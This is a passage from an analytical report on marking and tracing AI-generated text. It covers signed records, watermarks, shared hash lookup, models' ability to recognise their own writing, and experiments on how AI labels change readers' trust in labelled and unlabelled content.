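The "unknown" label matters because without it, every unmatched passage would be treated as the user's own. A model's earlier mistake, once thoroughly rewritten, would then count as independent support from a human. Even in the closed system above, about one in eleven passages with no detected mark is AI-written.

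A small experiment gives some idea of how well a text search could work. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write 41 short opinion pieces with a Claude chatbot available, then measured how much of each piece matched, word for word, an answer the writer had seen. A score of 1 means an exact copy. Writers who knew that an AI detector would scan their work scored 0.953, and the others scored 0.978. Ordinary text comparison against the chat log would have traced nearly all of this writing. But the participants were mostly friends and classmates who had about 15 minutes per piece and faced no penalty. A student who faced one would probably edit more.

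### Asking the model whether it wrote the text

If every lookup fails, the software could prompt the model to identify whether it generated the passage. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in up to 21 models. One setup closely resembles a user pasting in text, because the user's message contains a single answer and the model has to identify whether that answer is its own. Models generally did worse at this than at picking their own answer from a pair.

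The models also tended to identify text as their own when they rated it highly. Their accuracy was nearly perfect when the other text came from a much weaker model, and fell below chance when it came from a stronger one. After St. Amand and colleagues allowed for differences in strength, some self-recognition remained, and 19 of 23 model configurations still beat chance in the single-answer setup. This is evidence about models, but it is far too weak to justify a "model-written" label on a particular paragraph.

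An earlier test, *Know Thyself?* (2025), gave ten models two collections of 1,000 samples, each with 100 from every model. St. Amand and colleagues report that the models mostly attributed text to well-known model families, whatever its source.

Measuring a model's behaviour may work better than asking it whether it wrote a text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model's output has lower entropy (its word predictions are more certain) after it reads its own text than after it reads another model's. This held even when all the models had instructions to write as a pirate or a scientist. The provider could measure entropy without storing past answers. But a difference in averages isn't enough to classify one 50-word paragraph, and the method would need testing on human text and edited copies.

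One reason not to train models to recognise their own writing better is that it can make them favour their own answers when they act as judges, as St. Amand and colleagues found when they trained three models to do this. A "model-written" label might have the same effect, so software that asks a model to grade several texts should withhold the labels.

### Other closed systems

A company that chooses both its assistant and its document software could get close to the 90% example. The assistant could pass its signed records directly to the word processor, and the company's log would help when an edit broke the match. Young and colleagues suggest that organisations could use provenance internally for fraud prevention, risk management and accountability. An auditor, for example, could check which parts of a report came from a model. Coverage would stay high only while the text remained inside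 the company. If an employee pasted a paragraph into an e-mail to a customer, the open-web figures would be a better guide.

The sealed reasoning blocks in the large providers' APIs are already a closed system. They show that near-complete checking is practical at scale, although the providers do not sign the answers.

Software agents, which carry out tasks for their users, can also keep a signature attached, because they exchange structured messages instead of copying text through a clipboard. Egami and Hamasaki designed their signed envelope for such exchanges, but leave testing it with malicious agents to future work. If one agent summarises another's report, the original signature no longer matches the text, so the second agent has to sign the summary and refer back to the original.

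A publisher controls its articles from first draft to finished web page, so its software could record when a reporter inserts model output and sign the page with that record. Coverage on its own site could therefore be very high, but publishers show little sign of wanting to disclose AI use. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 200 articles flagged as AI-written, each from a different newspaper. The publisher disclosed nothing about AI use in 94.0% of cases, and the author disclosed nothing in 96.5%. Some of the flags may have been wrong, but only a great many errors would change the overall finding. One reporter appeared to have used AI to update and republish older, human-written stories. A signed edit history would have made that easy to see, provided the newspaper chose to show it to readers.

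Companies that collect training data would gain little from marks on the open web. Based on the open-web figures, a company that checked every page in a collection of one million AI-written pages and one million human ones could remove 70,000 AI pages, and 48.2% of the remaining pages would still be AI-written. A developer that generates its own training text is in a much better position because it can store a signed record with every example from the start. However, Egami and Hamasaki's experiment of this kind found only a small benefit.

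### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without adding a signature. If these models and other non-participants produce 30% of all AI text, at most 70% of AI text can carry a signature, even if the rest of the system works perfectly. If half of all text were AI-written, an unmarked passage would then have at least a 23% chance of having come from a model.

People who want to conceal AI use have the most reason to choose a model that doesn't mark its output, so coverage is likely to be lowest among the texts that teachers and editors most want to check.

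Open-weight models can remove other models' watermarks too. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, warns that the watermark disappears if someone runs the text through a local model, translates it into English and back, or rewrites the sentences a little. The warning is broadly right for a determined user, but its claim about light rewriting is too strong, since OpenAI's detector still found some passages after synonyms had replaced a quarter of the words.

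Marks can be useful for record-keeping even if they never catch a determined user, though this doesn't help a teacher who suspects cheating. Many people who copy an answer aren't hiding anything, and a mark would help a colleague who later wonders where a paragraph came from. Tabach's results partly support this, since even the writers who expected a detector left most of the copied text unchanged.

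### Why users and providers may resist

A provider that is alone in marking its text risks losing customers who want to hide their use of AI, and this risk shrinks as competitors start marking theirs. That is a good argument for requiring marking by law rather than leaving it voluntary. In August, TechRadar's *'I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers'* predicted that many people would leave Claude for ChatGPT or Gemini as long as Claude was the only one of the three to watermark text. The premise was doubtful, because Google said it already marked Gemini's text, and OpenAI has since announced watermarks for the EU.

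Search Engine Journal noted reports that open-source projects to bypass or disrupt the watermarks appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement.

Honest users also have a reason to object, because people think less of text when they learn that AI produced it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar penalty for a text article in a representative sample of UK adults, but limited effects beyond that.

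The penalty may depend on what readers think "AI-generated" means. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, the "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of headlines by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label. Ratings fell even when the headline was true or a person had written it. In the second, the label had no significant effect when participants were told that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. Without that explanation, participants assumed that AI had written the whole article. A signed record that distinguishes proofreading from full generation could spare honest users much of the penalty, if the program displaying the record shows that distinction.

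Providers pay for marking, while most of the benefit goes to readers and other companies. Closed systems largely avoid this problem because the company that pays for the marks also benefits from them. Google signed the EU's code of practice but warned that adding more rules while the technology is still developing could hurt Europe's competitiveness. EU fines now give providers a strong reason to watermark, but they have no comparable reason to sign chat answers because the code doesn't call for it.

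### Does partial labelling make other content look human?

Research on misinformation has found that warning labels on some false headlines made unlabelled false headlines more believable, an "implied truth effect". AI labels could similarly lead readers to assume that unlabelled text was written by a human.

The best direct evidence on text comes from Altay and Gilardi. In their first experiment, each participant saw 16 headlines, half of them written by ChatGPT. In one group, only four of the eight AI headlines were labelled, and the labels had no significant effect on how people rated the unlabelled headlines, whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. In the second experiment, the groups that saw labels saw them on every AI headline, and ratings of the unlabelled human headlines again did not change significantly. The average rose by 0.04 on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval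 −0.04 to 0.11).

Experiments with images more often find an effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images. Two groups saw labels on three of the AI images, and a third group saw no labels. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. Labelling lowered the ratings of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised those of unlabelled images by 0.057, about a fifth as much. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs but not for unlabelled AI images, so part of it may have been harmless, but the study was too small to settle this.

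*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments in which a total of 11,044 participants rated political news posts. Partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in posts with true claims. *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found only limited evidence that labels made unlabelled images shown later seem more likely to be human-made.

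Labels can also mislead people about whether a claim is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the US, split into three groups that saw no labels, correct labels or partly wrong labels. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants rejected it 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims next to real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims next to AI images. Many people seem to have taken the label as a judgment on whether the claim was true. Overall, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

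The results for text and images conflict less than they seem to. In the German experiment, the gain for unlabelled images was 1.9% of the rating scale. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, the confidence interval reaches about 2.2% of their scale, so the effect for headlines could be as large. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that any effect on text is small.

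Even a small increase in readers' belief that an unmarked post is real could be more than the missing mark justifies. In the German experiment, six of the nine unlabelled posts were real, so participants who knew this could reasonably have raised their estimate from 50% to 67%, but their estimates rose much less. With 3.5% coverage, a missing mark justifies an increase of only 0.9 percentage points, about half the increase in the experiment. Readers usually don't know the coverage, so they can't adjust for it.

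All these experiments used visible labels. A hidden watermark can't influence readers until a program shows them the result of a check, and the wording of that result matters. Readers could easily take "No AI mark found" next to an article as proof that a person wrote it, while "Origin unknown" would be harder to misread.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research on a "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrust AI-written content where they believe human and AI writing are mixed. If readers can't reliably tell the two apart, they can become suspicious of human authors too. Young and colleagues want to prevent similar distrust of authentic media that has no provenance record. As more publishers sign their work, a freelance writer who doesn't could seem less trustworthy for no good reason.

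### Which change would raise coverage most

The open-web example gives a rough way to compare improvements. The figures are again illustrative:

| Change | New assumption | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.5% |
| Every provider signs | 100% signed | 5.0% |
| Copy buttons keep the mark | Most receiving programs still drop it | About 3.5% |
| Receiving programs preserve marks | Most copied text still arrives without one | About 3.5% |
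| Both of the last two | 60% of copies include the mark, and programs keep 60% of those | 12.6% |
| Shared lookup | Readers can recover the record for 40% of signed text | 14.0% |
| Shared lookup built into common software | The same, with 80% of that text checked | 22.4% |

Better copy buttons and better receiving programs do little separately, because each depends on the other.

Shared lookup is the most promising single change for the open web, because it works after the mark is lost and doesn't require every program that handles the text to preserve it. A few large providers could cover much of the AI text by publishing hashes of their paragraphs through one service. Lookup would still miss rewritten text, and even if checks identified 22.4% of AI text, finding no mark would only lower the probability that a text is AI-generated from 50% to 43.7%.

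Somebody would have to run the service and protect its users' privacy. Young and colleagues call for more research on manifest stores, including whether to combine several companies' stores or keep them decentralised. The EU's rules on interoperable watermark detectors could help, since a system that sends a query to several providers' detectors could also send a hash to their databases.

Within one company, having the receiving program preserve the mark would probably help more than wider signing, because the company can already have its assistant sign every answer. A word processor that kept the signed original with each paragraph would still have it after someone changed a sentence.
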